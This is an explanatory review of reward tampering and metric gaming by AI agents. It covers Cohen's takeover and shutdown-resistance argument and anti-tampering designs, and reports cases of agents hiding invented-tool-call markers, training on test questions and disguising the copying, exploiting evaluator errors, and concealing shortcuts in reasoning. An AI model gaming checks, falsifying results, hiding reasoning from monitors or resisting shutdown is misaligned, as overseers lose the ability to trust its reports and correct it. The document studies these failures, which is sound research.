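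A laboratory can't use this result to build a trustworthy storage agent, because a knowledge-seeker wants storage only when storage helps it learn. The knowledge-seeker avoids faking its data because it doesn't care what the data show, as long as they are informative. A storage agent has to prefer some observations to others, which gives it a reason to fake the ones it prefers.

Ring and Orseau also let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best behaviour for a reinforcement learner with a box is then the same as for an agent whose only aim is to preserve itself. The learner can give itself full reward at every step, so it can lose only its ability to keep doing so.

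Unlike their rewards, disk space has no maximum. Yampolskiy lists the possibility that a machine would turn all available matter into memory to write down an ever larger reward. One terabyte holds 8 trillion binary digits, and each extra digit roughly doubles the largest number the agent can write. If the reported disk space could be a number of any length, an agent that faked it would still want more drives to store the digits of the false total.

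In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard responds to the delusion box by proposing that an agent calculate utility from its model of the world rather than directly from its observations. If the agent edits the counter, its model includes that edit and still contains 1 TB. The method needs an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. His proposal is a good answer when designers have specified which part of the model the agent should value, but it doesn't help an agent that has to work that out from its rewards.

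### What does the reward refer to?

An agent that learns what to value from its rewards has to guess what the rewards are for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent is likely to guess in a way that leads to tampering. If people send a high reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they like the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can prove it wrong.

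In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well, that the reward is the number on the box or that it is the number the camera reads. To test them, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which is evidence against the first hypothesis, the one the designers intended.

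By this argument, therefore, even a perfect measure of goodness fails if it reaches the agent through a physical channel. The same is true of disk space. The laboratory wants the agent to learn "reward is the storage on the drives", but "reward is the number the script returns" fits the data equally well.

Cohen's argument needs five assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
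- It plans rationally under uncertainty, and understands that information can be worth paying for.
- It doesn't consider the intended hypothesis far more plausible than the other one from the start.
- It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
- It is able to gain lasting control over its reward.

Even a small chance that reward follows the script can make tampering worth testing. Suppose the agent will run for a year, earning 11 a day for honest work, and can spend the first day editing the counter to 1,000 instead of renting storage. If reward follows the drives, the agent loses 10 by trying this. If reward follows the script, it gains 989 a day for 365 days, or about 361,000. The test is worthwhile if the agent thinks the chance that reward follows the script is more than about 1 in 36,000. This calculation ignores the possibility that someone notices, which an agent would have to take into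 account.

Cohen says the third assumption fails for some agents. A chess program can explain its rewards very simply, as the result of winning. The alternative explanation is that its rewards depend on what is recorded in a file on a computer on a planet. The program has no other use for these concepts, so it would consider this explanation too improbable to test. By contrast, a storage agent already has to understand scripts, file systems and computers to do its work, so it needs very little more to form the hypothesis that one of those scripts determines its reward.

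A laboratory could try to teach the agent the difference by forging the reading a few times and pressing a button to signal that those rewards don't count. But the evidence would also fit the hypothesis that reward is what the script returns unless someone has pressed the button. Cohen thinks enough complications of this kind might make the wrong hypothesis too elaborate for the agent to consider, and would like researchers to investigate this.

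Cohen expects an agent that has settled on the script to do much more than edit one number. People might restore the counter or switch the agent off, so it would try to prevent this. Raising its chance of permanent full reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999% would still be an improvement, and Cohen argues that the agent could take over the world to secure it. When his interviewer suggested that changing its own code would be easier, Cohen answered that this wouldn't stop anyone from shutting the agent down the next day. Taking over the world depends heavily on the fifth assumption, which no present system satisfies. The earlier steps need much less power, and an agent that can edit a file could carry them out.

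### Do trained agents want reward?

Alex Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning generally won't produce agents that mainly value reward. He rejects the idea that an agent would try to find out what earns reward and then pursue it.

His argument starts from how common training methods work: a training program uses reward to adjust the agent's neural network, and the agent may never observe the reward. If the agent rents drives in ten thousand training runs, training strengthens the habits and aims that made it rent them. It could end up valuing storage, the supplier's confirmation email, or several things that nobody has a name for. Training can't reinforce editing the counter, or any other strategy, until the agent tries it.

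Such an agent might later learn that an edit would bring it a reward of 1,000. If it values storage, it can also foresee that this reward would turn it into an agent that edits counters and stops renting drives. It would then avoid the edit, for the same reason as Everitt's realistic agent.

This objection is strong against the assumption that every reinforcement learner has reward as its goal by definition. It doesn't apply to designs that search directly for the plan with the highest predicted reward, such as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner. Even if the objection holds for trained networks, they could still come to tamper with their scores in at least two ways.

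The first is chance. If an agent has a one in a million chance of editing the counter in each training run, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a million runs. A reward of 1,000 then strengthens the edit far more than a reward of 11 strengthens a rental.

The second is breadth of training. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what each game rewards. Training on many kinds of tasks could similarly favour agents that try to work out what the grader is checking, because this helps with every task, while a preference for renting drives helps with only one. Turner's argument is therefore more convincing for an agent trained on one task than for a general one.

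Self-improvement can corrupt an agent's score even if no version of the agent has ever valued reward. If the agent automatically keeps whichever modification gives the highest reading, a single version with an edited counter will win, even if the edit was a mistake. An agent that values storage could prevent this by inspecting the winner before adopting it, but only if it has the authority to overrule the score.

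### Making the evaluator worse

An agent can also weaken its evaluator without touching any code, by producing work that is hard to assess. A storage agent might spread its files over thousands of small accounts in different formats, so that the laboratory can check only a few. Wang and Huang model how an agent divides its effort between measured and unmeasured qualities. They conjecture that making work hard to assess becomes worthwhile above some level of capability, and that a less capable agent puts all its effort into the work itself, favouring the qualities that the evaluator measures.

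Wang and Huang reason that ordinary work has diminishing returns. Suppose an agent with effort budget B earns a score of √B from its work, so one more unit of effort adds about 1/(2√B). This is 0.5 at a budget of 1 and 0.05 at a budget of 100. If a unit of effort spent on confusing the evaluator always adds 0.1, the agent should start doing this once its budget passes 25. Wang and Huang also conjecture that the designer may then get worse results from a more capable agent, at least over some range.

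They haven't proved either conjecture. The threshold depends on how the benefit of confusing the evaluator changes as the agent grows, and they haven't shown in general that the two curves cross only once. If evaluators learned to give low scores to anything they couldn't check, the benefit might be negative at every budget, and there might be no threshold. Their supporting assumption, that more capable agents are harder to evaluate, also seems more plausible for research papers than for terabytes, because writing data to a drive and reading it back is no harder when the agent that bought the drive is more capable.

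### Designs that remove the incentive

The obvious defence is to put the counter where the agent can't reach it. Yampolskiy thinks this will probably work for early systems, but that a superintelligent system could break the protection, get someone else to break it, or pressure its designers. Omohundro likewise expects a capable agent to treat any barrier to self-modification as a problem to solve. Some researchers have therefore looked for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering.

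*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes a principle called current-reward-function optimisation. The agent predicts the results of each plan and scores them with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. Suppose a plan replaces the scoring script with one that returns 1,000. The agent runs the current script on the future it predicts, gets 1 TB, and rejects the plan.

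The principle doesn't stop an agent from forging its input, because the present script returns 1,000 when applied to a future with a falsified capacity. Everitt and colleagues argue that false input needs its own remedy, such as basing the score on the agent's beliefs about the drives. The designer then has to give up learning from a bare reward signal and supply a good enough model of the world and a reward function that the agent can apply to imagined futures.

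The choice between a realistic and an ignorant agent also affects whether the laboratory can correct it. A realistic agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, so it will resist the laboratory's repairs. An ignorant agent plans as though its later behaviour won't change, so it has no reason to resist repairs, but also no reason to protect its reward function from damage.

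In decoupled approval, which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2020, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. Training then uses the supervisor's answer to adjust only the action the agent asked about.

Suppose the supervisor gives renting storage a 1 and forging a 0, but a forgery makes every answer 1,000. The agent forges 10% of the time. With ordinary feedback, forging earns 1,000 and renting earns 1, so training soon teaches the agent to forge. With decoupled feedback, questions about forging get an average answer of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100, and questions about renting get 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9. Forged answers contribute 100 to both averages, so renting still scores 0.9 higher.

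That advantage of 0.9 is hard to detect among answers that jump between 0 and 1,000, so learning may be slow. The method also fails if the corruption depends on the question, for example if the agent installs a program that returns approval only for forging. The supervisor also has to judge actions before seeing their results, which is the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton wanted to avoid. A laboratory that adopts decoupled approval has largely given up on disk space as the source of reward.

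Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator gives it rewards, and it tries to maximise only those it will receive in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so by the time the agent's actions can affect the outside world, it can earn no more reward in that episode, and it doesn't plan for later ones. It therefore has no reason to seek power outside the room.

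The mathematical guarantee applies only in the long run, after the agent has learned enough about its situation, and the version that Cohen and his colleagues analysed needs too much computation to build. The agent could also still tamper inside the room, by persuading or deceiving the operator into giving it full reward. In their later paper, Cohen and colleagues raise concerns about five approaches: such short-sightedness, imitating people, quantilisation, risk aversion and inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

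The sealed room prevents the agent from doing the task that a resource metric measures. The agent could write a plan for acquiring storage, and the operator could rate how good it looked. But the operator couldn't leave the room, spend a year carrying out the plan, and then reward the agent for the terabytes the plan produced.

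## What have self-improving systems done to their metrics?

The sealed room is hypothetical, but programs that rewrite parts of themselves have been running for almost fifty years. Several raised their scores without doing better work. None of these could rewrite itself completely, and each gamed its metric through a part of the measurement it could access.

### A rule that took credit for discoveries

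At Stanford University, Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko, the program that once sat idle overnight to avoid errors. It explored subjects such as elementary mathematics and chip design using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". Each heuristic had a numerical worth. Eurisko gave more attention to those with a high worth, and it raised the worth of any that had helped make a valuable discovery. It could also apply its heuristics to one another, so it kept producing new ones.

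One new heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat couldn't see what made it so good. He found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers after Eurisko had made a promising conjecture. Worth was supposed to measure how much a heuristic contributed to discoveries, but this one gained worth by being listed on discoveries it had contributed nothing to.

Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the program out of their reach. A heuristic could gain a high worth this way without having it as a goal, because a program that ranks its rules by credit will favour a rule that credits itself.

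Eurisko also succeeded on a test it couldn't alter. Lenat had it design fleets for a science-fiction war game by fighting simulated battles, and its fleet won a national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and a new Eurisko fleet won that year too. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win, because he had regularly weeded out bad designs and rules. Almost all the evidence about Eurisko comes from his own accounts, so it is hard to tell how much the program achieved alone.

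### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a change would help before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that makes the change first and then tests the result. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit other programs. This agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each round has four steps:

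- The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
- The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
- The parent adds this feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
- The new agent takes the benchmark. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is poor.

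Keeping weak agents was useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. A version of the system that always built on its latest agent made less progress.

The agents could rewrite their own prompts, tools and working methods. The language model stayed the same, and the agents couldn't change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Their self-improvement was therefore limited, though they did edit the code they used for editing.

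After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the original. Among other changes, the system had learned to replace specific text instead of overwriting a whole file, and to attempt a task several times and pick the best result.

### The agent that removed the markers

A separate experiment aimed to stop a language model from making up its own evidence. When the logs grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agents, sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text instead of running the command. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had run none of them.

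Zhang and colleagues needed an automatic way to detect made-up tool calls. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code put special markers in the log. The model read this log as it worked, and when it made up a tool call, it imitated the log's format, including the markers. Only the agent's code produced real markers, so a marker in the model's own text meant that the model had made up the call.

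Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It could earn up to one point per task for a log without invented tool calls. If the log had none, the agent could earn up to one more point for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

The system ran for 150 rounds. One agent scored 1.67, which two perfect tasks and one half-successful task would give. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use to recognise invented calls more reliably. They had then tried remedies such as deleting an invented result from the model's output. Zhang and colleagues judged that this agent had partly solved the problem without gaming the score.

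Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It removed the markers from its log, despite an instruction not to change them. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the checker found none in its text and recorded no invented calls. Like the forger, this agent changed its score without fixing the underlying problem.

It is unclear whether the agent meant to cheat. The comments in its code describe the change as a switch to a more structured log format, which a programmer might make just to tidy up. Either way, the agent that scored 2.0 would tend to have more descendants than the one that scored 1.67 honestly, and its descendants would inherit the broken detector. People could find the problem because the archive kept every change to the code.

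Zhang and colleagues hid the functions that checked for invented calls while the agents modified themselves. They found more frequent gaming when the functions were visible, but give no rates. Hiding the functions wasn't enough, since the agent with the perfect score never saw them. It could still see the markers in its own code, and the instruction to leave them alone was a hint that they mattered.

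### How much of the improvement was real?

The same system seems to have made real gains in coding. Zhang and colleagues tested its best agents with other language models and on Polyglot, a benchmark the agents had never attempted. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks involve writing a single file from scratch.

| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
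| SWE-bench, with the model used during evolution | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that evolved on Polyglot, which it can't have achieved by exploiting a quirk of SWE-bench. The Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the agent that evolved there. Some of this difference may be legitimate specialisation, because fixing a large Python project requires different tools from writing one new file.

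Part of the measured progress was also luck, which is another case of regressional Goodhart. During the search, the system tested its Polyglot agents on only 50 tasks, and the best one scored 38%, up from the original 14%. On the whole benchmark it scored 30.7%, so about two thirds of the apparent gain remained.

The two experiments also had different evaluators. SWE-bench runs tests on the software an agent has repaired, while the check for invented tool calls depended on markers that the agent's own code had to write.

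### Agents that train other models

An agent can improve only so far by rewriting its own tools if the language model inside it never changes. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can take the next step and train a model. The agents trained other, much smaller models and couldn't alter themselves, so this tests a skill that self-improvement would need.

Each agent received a base model, which had learned to predict text but had little or no training in following instructions. The agent had ten hours on one graphics processor to raise the model's score on one benchmark. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations. The agents could search the web, collect data and choose any training method. They were not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the evaluation code or hand in a different model. An AI judge checked the runs, and any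 run it caught breaking these rules received the base model's original score.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained for general use. In the extended evaluation, the judge flagged contamination (training on test material) 23 times across five agents. Some agents loaded the test set as training data. Others copied test questions into data they labelled synthetic, or studied which questions the model got wrong and wrote training examples to match. Opus 4.6 once renamed functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly failed to train its model and submitted a finished one from the internet.

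Some cases may not have been deliberate. The test questions for BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions, are stored online under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used them without recognising them as test questions. Early in one run, the same agent noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with a paid OpenAI service, but it did so more than four hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

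In earlier versions of the experiment, agents gamed the metric more crudely, and one edited the evaluation code to inflate its scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often agents take optional shortcuts, notes that several rules in the PostTrainBench instructions look like patches for problems in those early trials. Such rules stop known tricks, but the 23 flags came after the rules were added.

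### Agents that build other agents

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write the software around a fixed language model, which is closer to what the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Each agent had 12 or 24 hours to build a second agent that could solve, for example, mathematics problems or programming tasks. The first agent could test its work on practice questions, but the final score came from different questions, which Lu and colleagues kept in an isolated computing environment that the agent couldn't read.

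An AI auditor then read the logs and code from every run. It flagged five of the 117 runs, or about 4%, across 39 combinations of model and subject with three runs each. The flagged behavior did not inflate the final score in any of the five.

Gaming even seems to have been a waste of time. GPT-5.3-Codex accounts for at least three of the flagged runs, and each scored below the same model's clean runs on that subject:

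| Subject | Flagged run | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.7% | 25.0%, 38.3% |
| Software repair | 6.0% | 41.2%, 40.8% |
| Terminal tasks | 13.5% | 20.2%, 20.2% |

A flagged run by Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same as its best clean run, so the pattern doesn't always hold. These agents may have cheated because their honest attempts were already going badly.

While Lu and colleagues were developing the benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex found a more elaborate exploit. It deliberately built agents that failed, and the evaluation service's error messages revealed the answers to all 591 practice questions in science. The exploit didn't work on the final questions, but it would have been rewarded if the practice score had been used as the final score.

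This kind of isolation sometimes fails. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had looked for an evaluation's answers outside the test. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* also mentions OpenAI models leaving their test environment for the open internet.

### Do stronger models game more?

*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a long review on a personal website, reports that the research is consistent on this point and that stronger models game their metrics more often and more subtly. Rank and colleagues argue for a link between capability and rule-breaking because their best agent broke the rules most often, but their other results make the link look much weaker.

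| Agent | Average score | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 12 in 84 runs |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% | None |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 13.8% or 17.8%, depending on reasoning effort | 1 substantive flag |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3% | Cheated on four benchmarks |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 9.5% | Cheated on two benchmarks |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as capable as Opus 4.6 and had no flags. Kimi K2.5 was much weaker but cheated on four benchmarks. It had only one run for each of the 28 combinations, so it cheated in at least four of 28 runs (14%), a rate at least as high as Opus 4.6's 12 in 84. Eight of Opus 4.6's 12 flags were for HumanEval, a coding benchmark that it attempted only 12 times.

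The claim about subtlety is better supported, since Opus 4.6 disguised some of its copying while MiniMax M2.5 left a comment in its code about overfitting to the test. But if stronger agents hide gaming better, the judge will also miss more of it, and the flags will understate how often those agents game.

Lu and colleagues don't test the claim directly. In their tables, Claude Opus 4.7, which had the best results of the AI agents on software repair and terminal tasks, has no recorded flags. GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the weaker proprietary models, has the most flags.

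However, developers can apparently reduce gaming while making a model more capable, at least on problems designed to detect it. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests, Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, while the older Opus 4.6 gamed 45%. When the prompt discouraged gaming, the rates fell to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

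The opportunity to game seems to matter more than a model's strength. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) at a larger set of mostly software tasks. In the first set, o3 could see the entire scoring program, which METR suggested as a possible reason for the difference. This explanation fits what Zhang and colleagues noticed when they left their scoring functions visible. The two sets also differ in other ways, so visibility may not explain the whole gap. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time, so lack of knowledge wasn't the cause in at least one case.

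Pressure also affects whether agents break the rules. Lu and colleagues found that agents almost always refused a direct request to attack the evaluation. When the researchers instead withheld the access key that an agent needed to do the task, agents broke the rules in seven of eight runs. That is a small sample, but the rate is far higher than five in 117, and the models weren't any stronger.

### Gains that carried over

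A rising score is more convincing when performance also rises on something the search never measured. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the script that trains a small language model. After each edit, it trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change only if the model's error on held-back text falls. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the agent kept about 20 of roughly 700 changes, which together cut the time needed to match the performance of GPT-2, an early language model, by 11%. With 700 attempts, some changes could easily have passed by luck, but the improvements also worked on a model with twice as many layers.

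The review describes a similar result for a system called LIFE-HARNESS, which rewrites the software connecting a language model to its tools without changing the model. The researchers developed these changes on a model with 4 billion parameters, and the changes also helped seventeen other models. This would make sense if the main problems were malformed commands and outdated assumptions about the tools, because such faults affect every model that uses the same software.

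In a third case, the company Poetiq had a system write software to help models solve competitive programming problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 78.6% to 90.9%, and GPT-5.5 reached 93.9% with the same software, which shows that the gain didn't depend on one model's peculiarities. But both scores come from the same benchmark, so they are weaker evidence of improvement on other problems than the Darwin Gödel Machine's results on a second benchmark.

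Some apparent successes call for caution. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Google model to score 89% on BFCL, while Google's own version scored 67%. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* credits this kind of result to an "ungameable signal", since a function call is either correct or not. But the same agent had repeatedly used BFCL's test questions for training. The 89% run presumably passed the judge, since a flagged run would have received the untrained model's score. If the model did train on test questions, though, an exact check of its answers would not reveal it.

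### Punishing the confession

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is gaming its task. The number of shortcuts a model mentions is therefore another metric that training can distort.

Google described such a case in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from the accompanying safety report. Over the course of training, words associated with gaming became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of gaming in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took but failed to mention rose from 11.2% to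 36.4%.

Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, a shortcut earns 1, and training deducts 0.7 if the model's reasoning mentions the shortcut. A shortcut the model mentions then earns 0.3, less than honest work, while one it doesn't mention still earns 1. Training therefore discourages shortcuts that the model mentions and reinforces those it doesn't, even if the model has no plan to deceive.

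If the model had taken 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the total had grown by 26%, as the signs of gaming in its solutions did, it would have taken 1,260 by the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

On this estimate, silent shortcuts quadrupled, while the ones the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop is much larger because it measures how often certain words appeared, and the model may have begun to mention shortcuts more briefly or in different words. A developer who tracked only the original words would have thought that training had removed more than half of the gaming, when the model was gaming more.

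Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning, so the penalty no longer applied to that reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, though with only two small runs, the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

The blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. The policy keeps the written reasoning useful for detecting shortcuts, but Google has to discourage the shortcuts it detects in other ways, such as repairing the training tasks that made them possible.

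## What makes a metric hold up?

In Google's training run, one misplaced penalty made a model's written reasoning a misleading record of its shortcuts. Other metrics have held up under much stronger optimisation. AlphaZero was rewarded only for the results of its games, and it became a better player. In 2026, AI models searched for mathematical proofs on an enormous scale, and the proofs that passed a mechanical check were still valid.

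### Winning by the rules

A referee program for Go receives the moves, rejects illegal ones and works out who won. A player can affect the result only through its moves, which an opponent is trying to counter. The rules also fix the legal moves in advance, so a program that improves itself gets better at choosing among them but can't add new ones.

A win is worth +1 however large the margin, so one freak result can't outweigh a thousand ordinary games. A reward capped this low would normally soon stop guiding learning. Self-play avoids this because the opponent improves along with the player. But the player then wins about half its games however good it becomes, so its win rate no longer measures its progress. Researchers have to measure progress separately, for example by having the player face a fixed older version of itself.

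Even in Go, the rules in the code can differ from the game people have in mind. Human players usually agree at the end which stones are doomed and remove them, while a simple referee program counts every stone left on the board as alive. A player trained with that referee could learn to lure opponents into stopping early, and so win games that humans would have scored as losses. The rules also don't help if the player can edit the record of results, as Omohundro's chess robot could.

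### Proofs that a machine can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with help from the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof consists of roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that can verify mathematical proofs. Nobody could read all of it, but the next day the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

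The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes the correspondence between logic and programming that Lean relies on. A statement corresponds to a type, which describes what a program has to produce, and a proof corresponds to a program of that type. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and show that their sum is 2(m + n). A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. If an agent claimed that the sum was 2mn, the kernel would reject the proof, however well written it was.

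Checking proofs with a kernel makes luck harmless. If a laboratory keeps the one attempt in 100,000 that the kernel accepts, it has a proof, even if the agent found it by chance. By contrast, a heavy-tailed error can make an ordinary agent the winner when the laboratory keeps the best of 100,000 storage agents.

For one result in September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours, and they produced around 130 billion tokens (word fragments), according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The search made it more likely that some agent would find a proof, but it didn't make false proofs valid.

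A search on that scale might still find a bug in the kernel, and Lean has had bugs. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another. A Lean file can also add its own axioms, so an agent can prove the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. A laboratory therefore has to check which axioms a proof uses.

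### Did the proof answer the question?

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement that someone has to write. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a benchmark of mathematics problems translated into Lean and found that some translations left out part of the problem, added helpful assumptions, or covered only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers. A model that proves the easier version still gets full credit. Its proof is valid, but its total overstates how many of the original problems it solved.

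An agent that writes its own formal statements could open this gap on purpose. For example, it could assume a number that is both even and odd, then prove anything from that contradiction. The instructions for *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, therefore forbid weakening a statement or adding assumptions that make it trivial. They also require the agent to decide early which kind of number a statement is about, because a statement that is true of integers may be false of natural numbers. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5 instead of 3.

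Whether a translation is faithful is a matter of judgement, and *LeanReviewBench* (2026) has AI reviewers make it. Graders can also be too strict. AIProver's grading treats a statement that spells out a definition (e² = e) as different from one that uses the Lean library's name for the property ("idempotent"), although the two are mathematically equivalent. Sometimes the original problem is at fault, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) has a separate category for problems that are ambiguous or false as people first wrote them.

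But the judge has far less to read than before. The Riemann hypothesis takes one sentence to state: every non-trivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2. A mathematician can compare that sentence, and the definitions it depends on, with the Lean version, while the kernel checks the 17 million lines.

OpenAI's September result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions can break down. The model proved that a fluid starting at rest can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations stop working, while a smooth force acts on it. This establishes "statement C" of the official problem, which allows such a force, but doesn't establish that a singularity can develop without one.

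Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mechanical check covers only the code, so anyone who relies on the paper still has to verify it.

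Peter Woit of Columbia University makes a more serious complaint about OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI announced a proof that the pure form of the theory exists, and described this as part of another Millennium Prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit points out that the official problem excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes further properties, and argues that the Lean code proves only weak existence. If Woit is right, the proof may be valid but not meet the official problem's requirements.

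Mathematicians can also be dissatisfied with a correct proof of exactly the right statement. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper was correct but had learned very little from it. In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of its writer said that, as a journal editor, he would have put one of the papers "straight into the bin". The mathematician Terence Tao argued that month that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms mathematics.

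A count of proofs is much easier to game than a proof of a particular statement. An agent rewarded for each checked theorem could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on forever. A checked proof therefore works best as a metric when someone other than the agent chose the statement and had a good reason to want it proved.

### Paying for learning

An agent gets no reward for a proof until it is complete, so a beginner gets little guidance. Schmidhuber has long proposed a reward that starts sooner, compression progress, which an agent receives whenever its model of the world gets better at predicting or compressing what it observes. The usual argument is that an agent can't game this reward because it has to learn something to earn it.

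Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, show that this is true only if the laboratory measures progress in a particular way. It needs a sealed audit, a fixed hidden test that the agent can't choose, alter or inspect. For each question, the test takes the probability that the agent's model gave to the right answer and computes its negative logarithm. A model that gave the right answer 50% gets 0.69 on that question, and one that gave it 90% gets 0.11. The average over all questions is the test error E, and lower is better. After each step of learning, the agent receives

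reward = E before the step − E after the step

Suppose the test error goes from 3.0 to 2.2, then up to 2.5, then down to 1.9. The rewards are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1. This equals the difference between the first error and the last because the sum telescopes, meaning that each value in between is added once and subtracted once. Whatever the agent does along the way, its total reward equals its real improvement on the test.

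The negative rewards are essential. If the laboratory rewards improvement but doesn't penalize getting worse, an agent with a test error of 2 can learn something that lowers the error to 1, forget it, and learn it again, and so be rewarded twice for the same improvement.

| Step | Test error afterwards | Signed reward | Reward if losses are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Forget | 2 | −1 | 0 |
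| Learn again | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Forget again | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | 2 |

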